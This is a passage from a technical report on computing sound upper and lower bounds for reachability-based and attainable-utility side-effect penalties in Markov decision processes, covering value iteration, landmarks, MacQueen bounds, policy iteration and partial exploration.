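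This shortcut computes the formula in the 2020 paper, but not always the recursion. The recursion lets the agent choose its action based on where the reference agent is, which can raise the value in a model with randomness. At γ = 0.8, the best policy for getting the glass onto the shelf is *fast*, which succeeds with probability 0.9. If the reference agent will take ten steps in any case, the agent gains nothing by finishing sooner, and repeating *slow* gets the glass onto the shelf within those ten steps with probability 0.999. Krakovna and colleagues present the formula as a solution of the recursion, which is true in deterministic models but not in this example. Anyone who publishes a bound on the future-task value in a model with randomness therefore has to state whether it applies to the formula or the recursion.

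| Quantity in the 10,000-state model, γ = 0.99 | Separate computations | Operations per bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability of one action, deterministic | 2 searches | 10^5 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Full reachability table, deterministic | 10,000 searches | 5 × 10^8 | 0.5 seconds |
| Relative reachability or full table, with randomness | 10,000 optimisations | 7 × 10^11 | 11 minutes |
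| Attainable utility, 30 rewards | 30 optimisations | 2 × 10^9 | 2 seconds |
| Future-task formula from arrival times | 10,000 optimisations and as many fixed-policy runs | 8 × 10^11 | 14 minutes |
| Future-task recursion over pairs | 10,000 optimisations over pairs | 1.4 × 10^16 | 160 days |

The deterministic rows assume one outcome per action, and so 50,000 transitions.

### How the authors judged the cost

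Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the exact form of relative reachability is not tractable in environments more complex than gridworlds, because it requires the reachability between all pairs of states and a simulator for the baseline. Based on the counts above, this seems too pessimistic for a model that is already listed. It fits the agent they tested, which updated every pair of states that a newly observed transition might connect. With 10,000 states, a single observation could trigger up to 100 million updates.

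Turner and colleagues contrasted relative reachability, which uses all |S|² pairs, with their own attainable utility method, which only requires learning some Q-functions. They expected their method to "scale relatively smoothly". Relative reachability over 30 target states would take as much computation as 30 auxiliary rewards, so the saving comes only from measuring fewer things. Krakovna and colleagues suggested replacing the full set of states with representative ones. But an average over 30 targets is a different quantity from an average over 10,000, and we can't infer anything about the other targets from exact values for the 30 without a further argument connecting them.

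In practice, both groups turned to neural networks. The 2020 paper includes a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to collect coins. The exact method worked with two boxes and two coins but ran out of memory with three of each. Krakovna and colleagues therefore trained one network to estimate the value for any pair of starting state and goal state. It turned each of the two states into five numbers and computed the value from their product. Sharing the work in this way made the larger puzzle feasible. The network's agent averaged 1.04 side effects per episode there, compared with 3 for an agent without the auxiliary reward. On the smaller puzzle, it averaged 0.53, while the agent using the exact method caused none.

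Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) went further in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* and used a single auxiliary reward. They tested this in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns task reward by creating or removing cells of certain colours. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs the green cells, which don't affect the task reward.

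The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, which had nothing to do with green cells. A second network then spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward. The researchers froze the second network and trained the agent for 3.9 million steps with a penalty on changes in those Q-values. A full run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for the same learning method without the penalty.

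On the task used for tuning, the agent's side effects were 27.8% of the unpenalized agent's. On a task with cells that appear at random, they were 39%, and the agent earned 11% more task reward. Side effects fell less on the other two tasks, to about three quarters of the unpenalized agent's on one and 63% on the other, where task reward also dropped.

None of this gives a bound on an auxiliary value. Turner and colleagues say that the learned Q-function is a stand-in for the optimal one. Their training method estimates the value of the agent's current policy, so even a perfect estimate could be too low. A network can also err in either direction, and nothing in the training limits the size of the error. No exact calculation was available for comparison either. They put the number of states in the billions, but the agent's 25-by-25-cell view alone could show 2^625 patterns, or about 10^188,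 even if each cell could only be alive or dead.

Unexpected results are also hard to interpret without exact values. In SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, although more rewards had helped in the gridworlds. The measure may behave differently in a large world, or the networks may have learned the extra Q-functions badly. In an explicit model, sound bounds on the Q-values could distinguish between these explanations.

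### Lower bounds from a fixed policy

We can also share work between targets while keeping the bounds sound. The simplest way is to evaluate one fixed policy for all of them. R(x; y) is a maximum over policies, so the value of any policy is a sound lower bound, and for a fixed policy, one matrix gives the values for every pair of states.

Let P be the matrix whose entry P(i, j) is the probability that the policy moves the agent from state i to state j, and let I be the identity matrix. Define

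G = (I − γP)^(−1) = I + γP + γ²P² + …

Each power P^k contains the probabilities of being in each state after k steps, so G(i, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to j for an agent that starts in i. The agent makes no visits before it first arrives, and from then on its expected discounted visits are those of an agent that starts in j. If N is the time of the first arrival, this gives G(i, j) = E[γ^N] · G(j, j), and therefore

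E[γ^N] = G(i, j) / G(j, j).

This ratio is a lower bound on R(i; j). In the glass model at γ = 0.9, the policy that always chooses *slow* has G(table, shelf) = 8.18 and G(shelf, shelf) = 10, which gives the familiar 0.818. Three policies give these bounds from the table state:

| Policy | Bound for "shelf" | Bound for "broken" |
|---|---|---|
| Always *slow* | 0.818 | 0 |
| Always *fast* | 0.810 | 0.090 |
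| Toss a coin between the two | 0.813 | 0.058 |
| True reachability | 0.818 | 0.090 |

For each target, one may keep the largest bound found so far, and here *slow* and *fast* together recover both true values. A policy already computed for one target needs no further search and will often do well for nearby targets. A randomized policy is useful when little is known, because one that sometimes tries every action gives a positive bound for every target the agent can reach.

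For 10,000 states, computing the inverse takes about 10^12 multiplications and storing it takes 800 megabytes. Optimising separately for all 10,000 targets takes slightly fewer multiplications at γ = 0.99, but the operation count for the inverse does not depend on γ. At the laboratory robot's discount, the separate optimisations take 2.9 × 10^14 multiplications, nearly three hundred times as many as the inverse. Further policies also take less computation than the first, because a standard formula updates the inverse with about k · n² multiplications if the new policy differs from the old one in k states. Rounding errors in the inverse can grow as γ approaches 1, and a sound bound has to allow for them.

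In theory, the running-time exponent for inverting a matrix is no larger than the one for multiplying two. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof, formalized in the proof-checking program Lean, that the exponent for multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs an explicit method whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4. Maier points out that the result concerns asymptotic counts and doesn't change practical computing, so the figure of 10^12 still holds.

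### Landmarks

One way to get from x to z is to go to some third state y first. This gives the inequality

R(x; z) ≥ R(x; y) · R(y; z).

The proof uses a plan in which the agent follows the best policy for y until it reaches y, then switches to the best policy for z. The discounted value of this plan is the product on the right. If the agent passes through z on the way to y, it reaches its target early, which can only raise the value. The plan requires the agent to remember whether it has visited y, but in a listed model no plan that uses such memory can do better than the best memoryless policy for reaching z.

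In a deterministic model, the logarithm of R to base γ is the shortest distance, and the inequality becomes the triangle inequality, which says that the shortest route from x to z is never longer than the shortest route through y. In a model with randomness, the same logarithm acts as an effective distance. It is a quasimetric, meaning that the distance from x to y may differ from the distance from y to x. Route-planning programs use the triangle inequality to estimate distances on road maps from precomputed distances to a few landmarks, and the method also works for reachability.

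Let L be a landmark state. Going from x to L by way of z gives R(x; L) ≥ R(x; z) · R(z; L), and dividing by the last factor gives an upper bound:

R(x; z) ≤ R(x; L) / R(z; L), provided that R(z; L) is above 0.

One optimisation with L as the target gives the numerator and the denominator for every x and z. Ten landmarks take ten optimisations and give upper bounds on all 100 million pairs in the 10,000-state model. If the program has only bounds on the values for L, it divides the upper bound on R(x; L) by the lower bound on R(z; L).

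The lower bound R(x; L) · R(L; z) is harder to obtain because it contains R(L; z), the reachability of z from the landmark, which requires a separate optimisation for each z in a model with randomness. Using a fixed policy avoids these optimisations, since the ratio G(L, z)/G(z, z) is a lower bound on R(L; z) and can replace it in the product.

Suppose three corridors meet at a junction. When a robot tries to move one square, it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. At γ = 0.99, the reachability of the next square is 0.99 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.9875, and the reachability of a square k squares away is 0.9875^k. The robot is 10 squares from the junction in one corridor. The target is 4 squares from the junction in another corridor, which ends 5 squares beyond the target. The true reachability is 0.9875^14, or 0.839.

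| Landmark | From robot to landmark | Between landmark and target, either way | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.882 | 0.951 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| Dead end | 0.788 | 0.939 | 0.740 | 0.839 |

The junction on the way to the target gives an exact lower bound, and the dead end behind the target gives an exact upper bound. The bounds will rarely be exact in less tidy models, but the example shows that landmarks for lower bounds belong at crossing points and landmarks for upper bounds belong at the far edges of the model.

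Landmarks are especially effective at proving permanent losses. Suppose the robot can permanently lock the second corridor from outside, and the states record whether the corridor is locked. Let the landmark be the state in which the robot is at the dead end and the corridor is unlocked. Once the robot has locked the corridor, the landmark's reachability is 0. Every unlocked state can reach the landmark, so the upper bound on each unlocked state's reachability is 0 divided by a positive number, which is 0. One optimisation therefore proves that the robot can no longer reach any unlocked state.

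For harmless actions, the best landmark is the baseline state s′ itself. The inequality gives R(s; z) ≥ R(s; s′) · R(s′; z), so the drop for any target z is at most

(1 − R(s; s′)) · R(s′; z).

If the robot has moved one square and can move back with the same chance of slipping, R(s; s′) is 0.9875, and no target's reachability has dropped by more than 0.0125. Computing this bound takes one optimisation instead of 10,000. Much of a robot's activity is movement it can soon reverse, so a program could run this test first and run the 10,000 optimisations only for actions that fail it. Breaking a vase always fails the test, because the robot can then no longer reach the baseline, and the bound allows a drop of up to the target's whole baseline reachability.

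### Setting aside many targets at once

A target's drop is at most its baseline reachability R(s′; y), so a small upper bound on R(s′; y) is enough to show, without any computation for the current state, that the target contributes almost nothing.

The easiest such bound to compute is again γ^d, where d is the fewest steps in which the agent could get from s′ to y. We can find d for all targets at once with a breadth-first search that treats every possible outcome of an action as if the agent could choose it. The search also identifies the targets that the agent can never reach. The bound is loose when success is possible but unlikely. On the jammed shelf, where *slow* works one time in a million, the search finds a one-step path, so the upper bound is 0.99 although the reachability is 0.0001.

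Pooling targets gives a tighter bound. Let Y be a set of states, and let R(x; Y) be the reachability of the set, where the agent arrives once it enters any member. Reaching a member y means entering Y, so R(x; y) ≤ R(x; Y) for every y in Y. Optimising for a set takes no more computation than optimising for a single state.

In the 10,000-state model, dividing the targets into 100 sets of 100 and optimising for each set takes seven seconds. If 80 of the sets have a reachability below 0.001 from the baseline, each of their 8,000 members has a drop below 0.001. The remaining 2,000 targets need their own optimisations, making 2,100 in total instead of 10,000, which takes about two and a half minutes per bound instead of eleven. The saving depends on choosing sets whose members are hard to reach for the same reason, such as all states in which a particular door is open. If every set contains a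 nearby state, pooling rules out nothing. Pooling targets doesn't change the model's states; a later section describes how to make the model smaller by replacing groups of states.

### Bounding many auxiliary rewards from a few

For auxiliary rewards, the work can be shared because optimal value is a convex function of the reward. For a fixed policy π with matrix G, the value of a reward r that depends on the state is the product G · r, a weighted sum of the rewards in which the weights are the expected discounted visits. The optimal value is the largest of these sums over all policies, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also multiplies its optimal value by that number. If r = w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k and no weight is negative, then

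V_r(x) ≤ w₁V₁(x) + … + w_k V_k(x),

where V_i is the optimal value function of r_i. The right-hand side is what the agent could collect if it could follow a different best policy for each part of the reward at the same time.

Evaluating the policies already available gives a lower bound. The best policy for r₁ is also a policy for r, and its value for r is the same weighted sum of its values for the parts. Reinforcement learning researchers call this idea successor features. They store a policy's expected discounted visits, or summaries of them, and use these to evaluate the policy on a new reward without solving the model again.

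The two bounds can be close, as in the glass model. Rewards for single arrivals behave in the same way, so let one reward give 1 when the glass arrives on the shelf and another give 1 when it breaks. At γ = 0.9, their optimal values at the table are 0.818 and 0.09. For a reward that gives 0.5 for either event, the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.818 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.454. *Slow* has value 0.409 and *fast* has value 0.45, so the true value lies between 0.45 and 0.454, and it is in fact 0.45.

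The upper bound becomes loose when the agent can't collect the parts of the reward at the same time. Suppose the agent can stay in either of two rooms or move between them in one step. One reward gives 1 for every step in the first room, and another gives 1 for every step in the second. At γ = 0.99, an agent in the first room has optimal values of 100 and 99 for the two rewards, so the convexity bound on their sum is 199. But the summed reward is 1 at every step in either room, so its optimal value is exactly 100.

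Convexity is therefore most useful when a designer builds many rewards from a small number of features. A thousand weightings of ten features need only ten optimisations, as long as no weight is negative. Convexity helps much less with the rewards that Turner and colleagues used, which assign an independent random number to every state. Combining a few such rewards to match another one leaves a remainder. If the remainder is never more than e, it raises the upper bound by at most e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a remainder of 0.01 per step adds 1 to a value that is at most 100, and independent random rewards will usually leave a far larger remainder.

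For rewards without any structure, the distance between the two states gives a better bound. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from s to s′ for certain in k₁ steps, and back in k₂ steps, then no reward between 0 and 1 has optimal values at the two states that differ by more than

(1 − γ^max(k₁, k₂)) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, this is 1 for states one step apart and 9.6 for states ten steps apart, compared with a largest possible value of 100.

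Their result assumes that the agent is certain to arrive in a known number of steps, but the landmark argument works without this condition. From s, the agent can go to s′ and then act optimally, losing nothing on the way because no reward is negative. Hence V_r(s) ≥ R(s; s′) · V_r(s′), and the drop in value from s′ to s is at most (1 − R(s; s′))/(1 − γ). Swapping the two states in the inequality bounds the rise. For two neighbouring squares in the slippery corridor, the values differ by at most 1.25. Two optimisations, one for each direction, therefore bound the change in value for every auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, however many there are. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step extends this to negative rewards, because it raises all values by c/(1 − γ) and leaves their differences unchanged.

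## Bounding one discounted value from both sides

When γ is below 1, a program can bound a value by running value iteration twice, once from a known lower bound and once from a known upper bound. The true value stays between the two results, and each sweep multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ.

### Two runs that close in on the value

Let V be a vector, meaning a list with one number for each state. For a target y, one update keeps V(y) = 1 and replaces the number at every other state x by

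(TV)(x) = γ · max over actions a of Σ p(z | x, a) · V(z).

Here T stands for the update of all states at once, which is one sweep. The procedure has three steps.

1. Set L to 0 and U to 1 in every state except y, where both are 1.
2. Replace L by TL and U by TU.
3. Stop if U − L is small enough in the states of interest. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The true value stays between the two bounds for two reasons. First, raising entries of V never lowers an entry of TV, because the probabilities and γ are not negative. Second, the update leaves the true reachabilities R unchanged, because they satisfy the recursion from the first section. At the start, L ≤ R ≤ U in every state. Updating all three vectors preserves this order, so TL ≤ R ≤ TU, and the same holds after every later sweep.

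To bound the gap between U and L, take any state x other than y and let a be the action that attains the maximum for U. The update of L could also use a, so (TL)(x) is at least γ · Σ p(z | x, a) · L(z). The new gap at x is therefore at most γ times an average of the old gaps, and hence at most γ times the largest old gap. After k sweeps, no gap exceeds γ^k. This bound gives the earlier figures of 688 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and 287,000 at the laboratory robot's discount.

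A retry model with two states illustrates the procedure. An attempt from x reaches y with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent at x, just as *slow* does with the glass. At γ = 0.9, the true value is again 9/11, or about 0.8182, and each update replaces v, the number at x, with 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v).

| Sweeps | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
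| 2 | 0.6525 | 0.855 | 0.2025 |
| 3 | 0.7436 | 0.8348 | 0.0911 |
| 9 | 0.8176 | 0.8183 | 0.0008 |

Each sweep multiplies the gap by 0.45 rather than 0.9, because half of the probability leads to y, where the gap is zero. Nine sweeps are therefore enough to reach a gap of 0.001, while the general guarantee only ensures this after 66.

The gap between the bounds equals the guaranteed maximum in states from which the agent can never reach the target. In the glass model with "shelf" as the target, the lower bound for a broken glass is 0 from the start, but the upper bound after k sweeps is γ^k. Such states are common in side-effect problems because the penalties are meant to detect lost options. It therefore helps to run one search backwards from the target first and set both bounds to 0 in every state the search doesn't reach.

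The order of the updates also matters. A program can use each new number as soon as it has computed it, which is called the Gauss-Seidel method. The bounds stay sound because the order-preserving argument applies to one state at a time. In a deterministic corridor of 100 squares, each ordinary sweep carries the target's value one square further, while a single Gauss-Seidel sweep that starts next to the target and moves outwards sets every lower bound to the true value. *Value and Policy Iteration* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, includes a proof that this variant never does worse than ordinary sweeps if the first ordinary sweep would move every number towards its true value or leave it unchanged.

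### Auxiliary rewards need only one run

For an auxiliary reward r between 0 and 1, the update is

(TV)(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(z | s, a) · V(z)].

No state has a fixed value now. The lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1/(1 − γ), the discounted total when every step has reward 1. Starting L at 0 and U at 1/(1 − γ) gives sound bounds by the same proof.

The second run turns out to be unnecessary. *IE 3186*, a set of lecture notes on approximate dynamic programming, uses the rule that adding a constant c to every entry of V adds exactly γc to every entry of TV. Since U starts 1/(1 − γ) above L in every state, after k sweeps it is exactly

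γ^k / (1 − γ)

above L. A program can run the lower sequence alone and add this number at the end. The shortcut fails for reachability, because the target's value stays at 1 whatever happens to the other states.

The formula also gives the number of sweeps needed to guarantee a given gap. With γ = 0.996, as in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, a gap of 0.001 takes 3,102 sweeps. For their 30 rewards in the 10,000-state model from the previous section, this comes to about nine seconds.

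The attainable utility penalty uses Q-values, which take one more step to bound. The Q-value of action a in state s lies between r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(z | s, a) · L(z) and the same expression with U in place of L. The gap between these two bounds is at most γ times the largest gap between L and U in any state.

### A test for any candidate vector

The bounds so far are sound because of where they started. A different argument makes the starting point irrelevant:

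- If TV ≤ V in every state, so that one update raises no entry, then V is an upper bound on the true values.
- If TV ≥ V in every state, so that one update lowers no entry, then V is a lower bound.

For the upper bound, applying the update to both sides of TV ≤ V gives T(TV) ≤ TV, and repeating this gives a sequence that starts at V and never rises. When γ is below 1, value iteration converges to the true values from any starting vector, so V cannot be below them. The proof for lower bounds is the same with the inequalities reversed.

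In the retry model, one update lowers a guess of 0.85 to 0.8325, so 0.85 is an upper bound, and raises a guess of 0.8 to 0.81, so 0.8 is a lower bound. These two updates are enough to prove that the true value lies between 0.8 and 0.85, wherever the guesses came from.

The test can reject a correct bound, so a failure does not show that the bound is wrong. Suppose a third state leads to x with certainty, so that its true value is 0.9 × 0.8182 = 0.736. Then 0.74 for this state and 0.9 for x are both correct upper bounds, but the update raises 0.74 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the vector fails the test.

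*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) bases its certificates on this test, which it calls fixed point induction. The paper covers the undiscounted case, where the upper-bound half of the test still holds for reachability but the lower-bound half needs an extra condition, which the next section explains.

### Turning a learned value function into a bound

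Most guesses fail both halves of the test, since an update raises some entries and lowers others. A shift repairs this. Let M be the largest change TV − V in any state and m the smallest, which may be negative. Then

V + m/(1 − γ) ≤ true value ≤ V + M/(1 − γ).

To see why the right-hand side is an upper bound, call it W. By the constant rule, TW is TV + γM/(1 − γ). Since TV is at most V + M, TW is at most V + M/(1 − γ), which is W, so W passes the test. For reachability, the changes must include the target's own change of 0, so that M is never negative and m is never positive. The proof then holds. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) contains a related theorem for Q-values, in which the correction to an estimate is the optimal value of a second task whose reward is the estimate's one-step error.

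Suppose a neural network has learned an auxiliary value function at γ = 0.996, and one update changes no entry by more than 0.01. The true values then lie within 2.5 of the network's output, on a scale from 0 to 250. These bounds are too wide for most penalties, but a program can tighten them by continuing to sweep from the network's output. It needs about 2,100 sweeps to reduce the gap between the bounds to 0.001, compared with 3,100 from scratch.

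The program has to check every state. Suppose state A leads to state B with certainty, and B gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99, the true values are 99 for A and 100 for B. A network that outputs 0 for both passes the check at A, because 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0. The check shows a change only at B, where it is 1, and this raises the upper bound to 100. Checking a random sample of states would miss B most of the time in a large model.

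In an explicit model, the full check takes a single sweep, which is about a ten-thousandth of a second for the 10,000-state model. It cannot be done in SafeLife, which has far more states than any computer can visit. So the lack of a model small enough to check the network against is a bigger obstacle to using learned values in a safety argument than the network itself.

### Stopping sooner

The same shift gives a better stopping rule for value iteration. Since W is an upper bound, so is TW, and it is at least as tight. Written out, this gives

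TV + γm/(1 − γ) ≤ true value ≤ TV + γM/(1 − γ).

These are the MacQueen bounds, named after the statistician James MacQueen. They take almost no extra work, since the program computes TV anyway and only has to record the smallest and largest change. *IE 3186* and *Value and Policy Iteration* both prove that the bounds hold and never get worse from one sweep to the next.

One use is to repair the stopping rule from the first section, which assumes that a small last change means a small error. With a discount, the error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last iteration. If that change is one millionth, the error is at most 0.00025 at γ = 0.996 and at most 0.04 at the laboratory robot's discount.

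The gap between the MacQueen bounds depends on M − m, the spread of the changes, which can be zero even when the changes are large. Suppose the two rooms from the previous section have a reward of 1 for every step in the first room and γ = 0.99. Starting from zero, the first sweep gives 1 and 0, and the second gives 1.99 and 0.99. The second sweep changes both entries by 0.99, so M = m, and both bounds equal the true values of 100 and 99. The general guarantee still allows a gap of 98 at that point.

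How often this happens depends on the model. *Value and Policy Iteration* relates the speed to the second-largest eigenvalue of the best policy's transition matrix, which measures how slowly the influence of the starting state fades. In *Revisiting Value Iteration*, Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) prove that the spread shrinks faster than γ per sweep if the optimal policy is unique and leads from every starting state into the same set of states, which the agent then keeps revisiting. When they ran value iteration on a random ten-state model, the spread fell much faster than the discount alone would suggest, even at γ = 0.999.

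Irreversible side effects violate this condition. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that a vase is intact, and a broken vase stays broken. Starting from zero, sweep k changes the intact state by γ^(k−1) and the broken state by 0. The MacQueen gap is then γ^k/(1 − γ), the same as the plain method's. Because the agent can never leave the broken-vase states, a partial remedy is to treat them as a separate model and compute their bounds only from the changes in those states.

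For reachability, the MacQueen upper bound lets a program skip the upper run, but whether this saves work depends on γ. In the retry model at γ = 0.9, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes 18 updates of x with two runs (nine sweeps each) and 12 with the lower run and the MacQueen bound. At the laboratory robot's discount, two runs take 20 updates and the lower run with the MacQueen bound takes 26, because the factor γ/(1 − γ) has grown from 9 to more than 41,000.

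Bounds also let the program drop actions. If the upper bound on an action's Q-value is below the lower bound on the state's value, the action cannot be optimal. In the glass model at γ = 0.9, after two sweeps the upper bound on waiting at the table is 0.81 and the lower bound on the table state's value is 0.8145. The program can therefore leave *wait* out of later sweeps, which shortens them.

### Policy iteration and linear programming

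In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) notes that the work of most algorithms for discounted models grows with 1/(1 − γ). Policy iteration depends on γ much less in practice. It computes the exact value of one policy by solving a system of linear equations, switches every state to the action that looks best under those values, and repeats this until no action changes. The final policy is optimal and its values are exact.

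In the glass model at γ = 0.9, suppose the first policy is *fast*, with a value of 0.81 at the table. Under these values, *slow* is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.81) = 0.8145, so the policy changes to *slow*. The new policy has a value of 9/11 at the table, and no other action does better, so the algorithm stops.

It also gives sound bounds if it stops early. The value of any policy is a lower bound (see the previous section), and adding the shift gives an upper bound. For *fast*, one update raises the table's value by 0.0045 and changes no other value, so the true value is at most 0.81 + 0.0045/0.1 = 0.855.

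Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, cite a proof that the number of rounds in policy iteration grows no faster than the number of state-action pairs times log(1/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ). For the 10,000-state model at γ = 0.99, that product is about 23 million, though policy iteration usually stops after a few rounds. Most of the time goes to solving the linear system in each round. Standard elimination on 10,000 equations takes about 3 × 10^11 multiplications, or five and a half minutes per round, though solvers that exploit the many zeros in the system can be far faster. Two-sided value iteration takes a seventh of a second in total at γ = 0.99 and about a minute at the laboratory robot's discount. Policy iteration is therefore most attractive when γ is extremely close to 1, when the equations are easy to solve, or when someone needs the exact value as a fraction. Chatterjee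 and colleagues call it the most efficient exact method in practice, but add that value iteration often outperforms it, though by less than researchers used to believe.

Modified policy iteration replaces the linear system with a few sweeps that follow the current policy. With five actions per state, each of these sweeps takes a fifth of the multiplications of a sweep over all actions. The method is sound only for lower bounds. In the glass model, following *wait* from an upper bound of 1 gives 0.9 and then 0.81, which is below the true value of 0.818.

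Linear programming uses the one-update test directly. It looks for the vector with the smallest sum among all vectors that satisfy

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(z | s, a) · V(z)

for every state and action. These constraints express TV ≤ V, so every solution is an upper bound, and the smallest one is the vector of true values. The 10,000-state model needs 50,000 constraints. Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that linear programming has a guaranteed polynomial running time, and that practitioners rarely use it because the iterative methods do better on realistic models. Its main advantage here is flexibility. A designer can require V to be a weighted sum of ten chosen features and let the solver find the weights. The result may be loose, but if it satisfies all the constraints it is a sound upper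 bound.

### Values for a few start states

A penalty for one action needs each target's reachability only from the current state and from the baseline, but a sweep updates every state. Partial exploration avoids most of this work. *B³RTDP* (2022) credits the basic algorithm, bounded real-time dynamic programming, to McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon (2005). Ashok and colleagues describe the version for reachability:

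1. Keep L and U for every state, with 0 and 1 for states that the program has not yet visited.
2. Simulate a run from the start state, always taking the action with the highest upper bound. Choose among its possible outcomes with weights proportional to probability times gap.
3. Update the visited states in reverse order, from the end of the run back to the start.
4. Stop when the gap at the start state is small enough.

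Every update preserves soundness, and unvisited states keep trivially true bounds, so the resulting bounds are as sound as those from full sweeps. Following the action with the highest upper bound makes the search efficient, because either that action's value matches its bound, or the bound falls and the search switches to another action.

In the slippery corridor from the previous section, with γ = 0.99, a target three squares away has a reachability of 0.963. Any route that takes four or more steps has a value of at most 0.99^4 = 0.961. Once the program has a lower bound above 0.961 for the direct route, it can ignore everything four or more steps away in other directions, however large the building is.

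Partial exploration works much less well for a lost target. To prove at γ = 0.99 that the target's reachability is below 0.001, the program may have to explore everything within 688 steps, and a backward search or a landmark proves this with less work. Partial exploration also suits auxiliary rewards poorly. *Playing Games with your PET* (2024), about a partial-exploration tool, explains that the method depends on an upper bound known in advance, which reachability has and undiscounted total reward lacks. Discounting supplies one, but at γ = 0.996 the bound is 250, and an unvisited state can affect the start state's value by more than 0.001 from up to 3,100 steps away, which is farther than most of the listed models extend.

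Ashok and colleagues also found that the algorithm performs poorly when the routes to the goal are improbable or the agent has many choices. In their example, a protocol fails only if three messages in a row get lost, and each success returns it to the start, so a simulated run can take a long time to reach the failure state. They grow a search tree from the start state and begin simulations at its leaves, which reaches the rare states sooner. On models too large for ordinary value iteration, this hybrid worked on a broader range of cases with little overhead. A discount limits the problem, because at γ = 0.99, cutting off any run after 688 steps lowers the computed value by at most 0.001.

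### The error of paying for every visit

All of these methods give correct bounds for whatever reward the program contains, but it is easy to write down the wrong reward. Discounted reachability counts only the first arrival at the target state. A natural encoding gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in that state, so it counts every visit.

Suppose a robot can press a button that lights a lamp for exactly one step, and the target is "lamp on". At γ = 0.9, the target's discounted reachability is 0.9 with the lamp off and 1 with it on. If every visit to the target instead earns a reward of 1, the robot keeps pressing the button, and the optimal values are 4.74 with the lamp off and 5.26 with it on. Multiplying by 1 − γ, which is how such totals are usually rescaled to between 0 and 1, gives 0.474 and 0.526 rather than the reachability values.

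The rescaling is correct only if the agent can stay in the target. In that case, the agent collects rewards forever from its first arrival, worth 1/(1 − γ) at that time, and multiplying by 1 − γ leaves E[γ^N]. If reaching the target ends the run, the agent collects only one reward and no rescaling is necessary.

Krakovna and colleagues rely on the first of these conditions without stating it. An appendix to their 2018 paper extends reachability to states that resemble the target, by rewarding the agent at each step according to the resemblance. They then claim that if only an exact match counts, the new definition equals discounted reachability. In their proof, the agent receives the full reward at every step after it first arrives, which assumes that it stays. The lamp is a counterexample. In the main text, where they relate reachability to attainable utility, they do require that the agent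 cannot reach the state again in the same episode.

The mistake changes how much each target counts. Let V be the optimal value with a reward of 1 per visit. By the same argument as for the visit counts G in the previous section,

V(x) = R(x; y) · V(y).

After rescaling, each target's drop is therefore weighted by (1 − γ) · V(y). This weight is 1 for a state in which the agent can stay, and 0.004 at γ = 0.996 for one that can occur only once, such as a vase in mid-fall. Dividing V(x) by V(y) recovers the reachability, so results already computed this way can be corrected. To bound the reachability, the program divides the lower bound on V(x) by the upper bound on V(y), and the upper bound on V(x) by the lower bound on V(y).

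For their comparison with relative reachability, Turner and colleagues dealt with the problem by using one reward per state and clipping the Q-values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping in every update gives an exact result, because the target's value stays at 1 and the other states follow the recursion for R. In the retry model, with a target in which the agent can stay, this gives 0.818. If the values are clipped only once at the end, 8.18 and 10 both become 1, so the delay no longer affects the result. At γ = 0.996, any such target within 1,377 steps would count as fully reachable. Turner and colleagues probably clipped in every update, because their relative reachability agent put the vase back in the conveyor-belt world, as it would if the penalty still counted delays.

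The simplest safeguard is the set-up at the start of this section, which fixes the target's value at 1 and never updates it.

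## Bounding reachability without a discount

When γ is below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest gap between the bounds by at most γ. At γ = 1 this guarantee no longer holds, and the shift by 1/(1 − γ) that turns any guess into a bound is undefined. The lower bound can then rise so slowly that it seems to have converged, and the upper bound can stop above the true value. The undiscounted case matters mainly for reachability, because an auxiliary reward received at every step can sum to infinity.

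### Slow from below, stuck from above

Haddad and Monmege's *Reachability in MDPs* (2014) describes a chain of states on which the ordinary stopping rule fails. The agent starts between two corridors, with the target at the end of one and a trap at the end of the other. Its first step leads into each corridor with probability 1/2. Every later step takes it one state further with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns it to the start. By symmetry, it reaches the target with probability 1/2.

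If each corridor takes 20 steps, value iteration from zero needs 20 sweeps to change the value of the start state. The 20th sweep raises it to 2^−20, or about 0.00000095, and changes no other value. A program that stops when no value changes by more than one in a million, a common threshold, stops there and returns a probability of nearly zero. An average run lasts 1.57 million steps, and the lower bound needs millions of sweeps to get close to 0.5.

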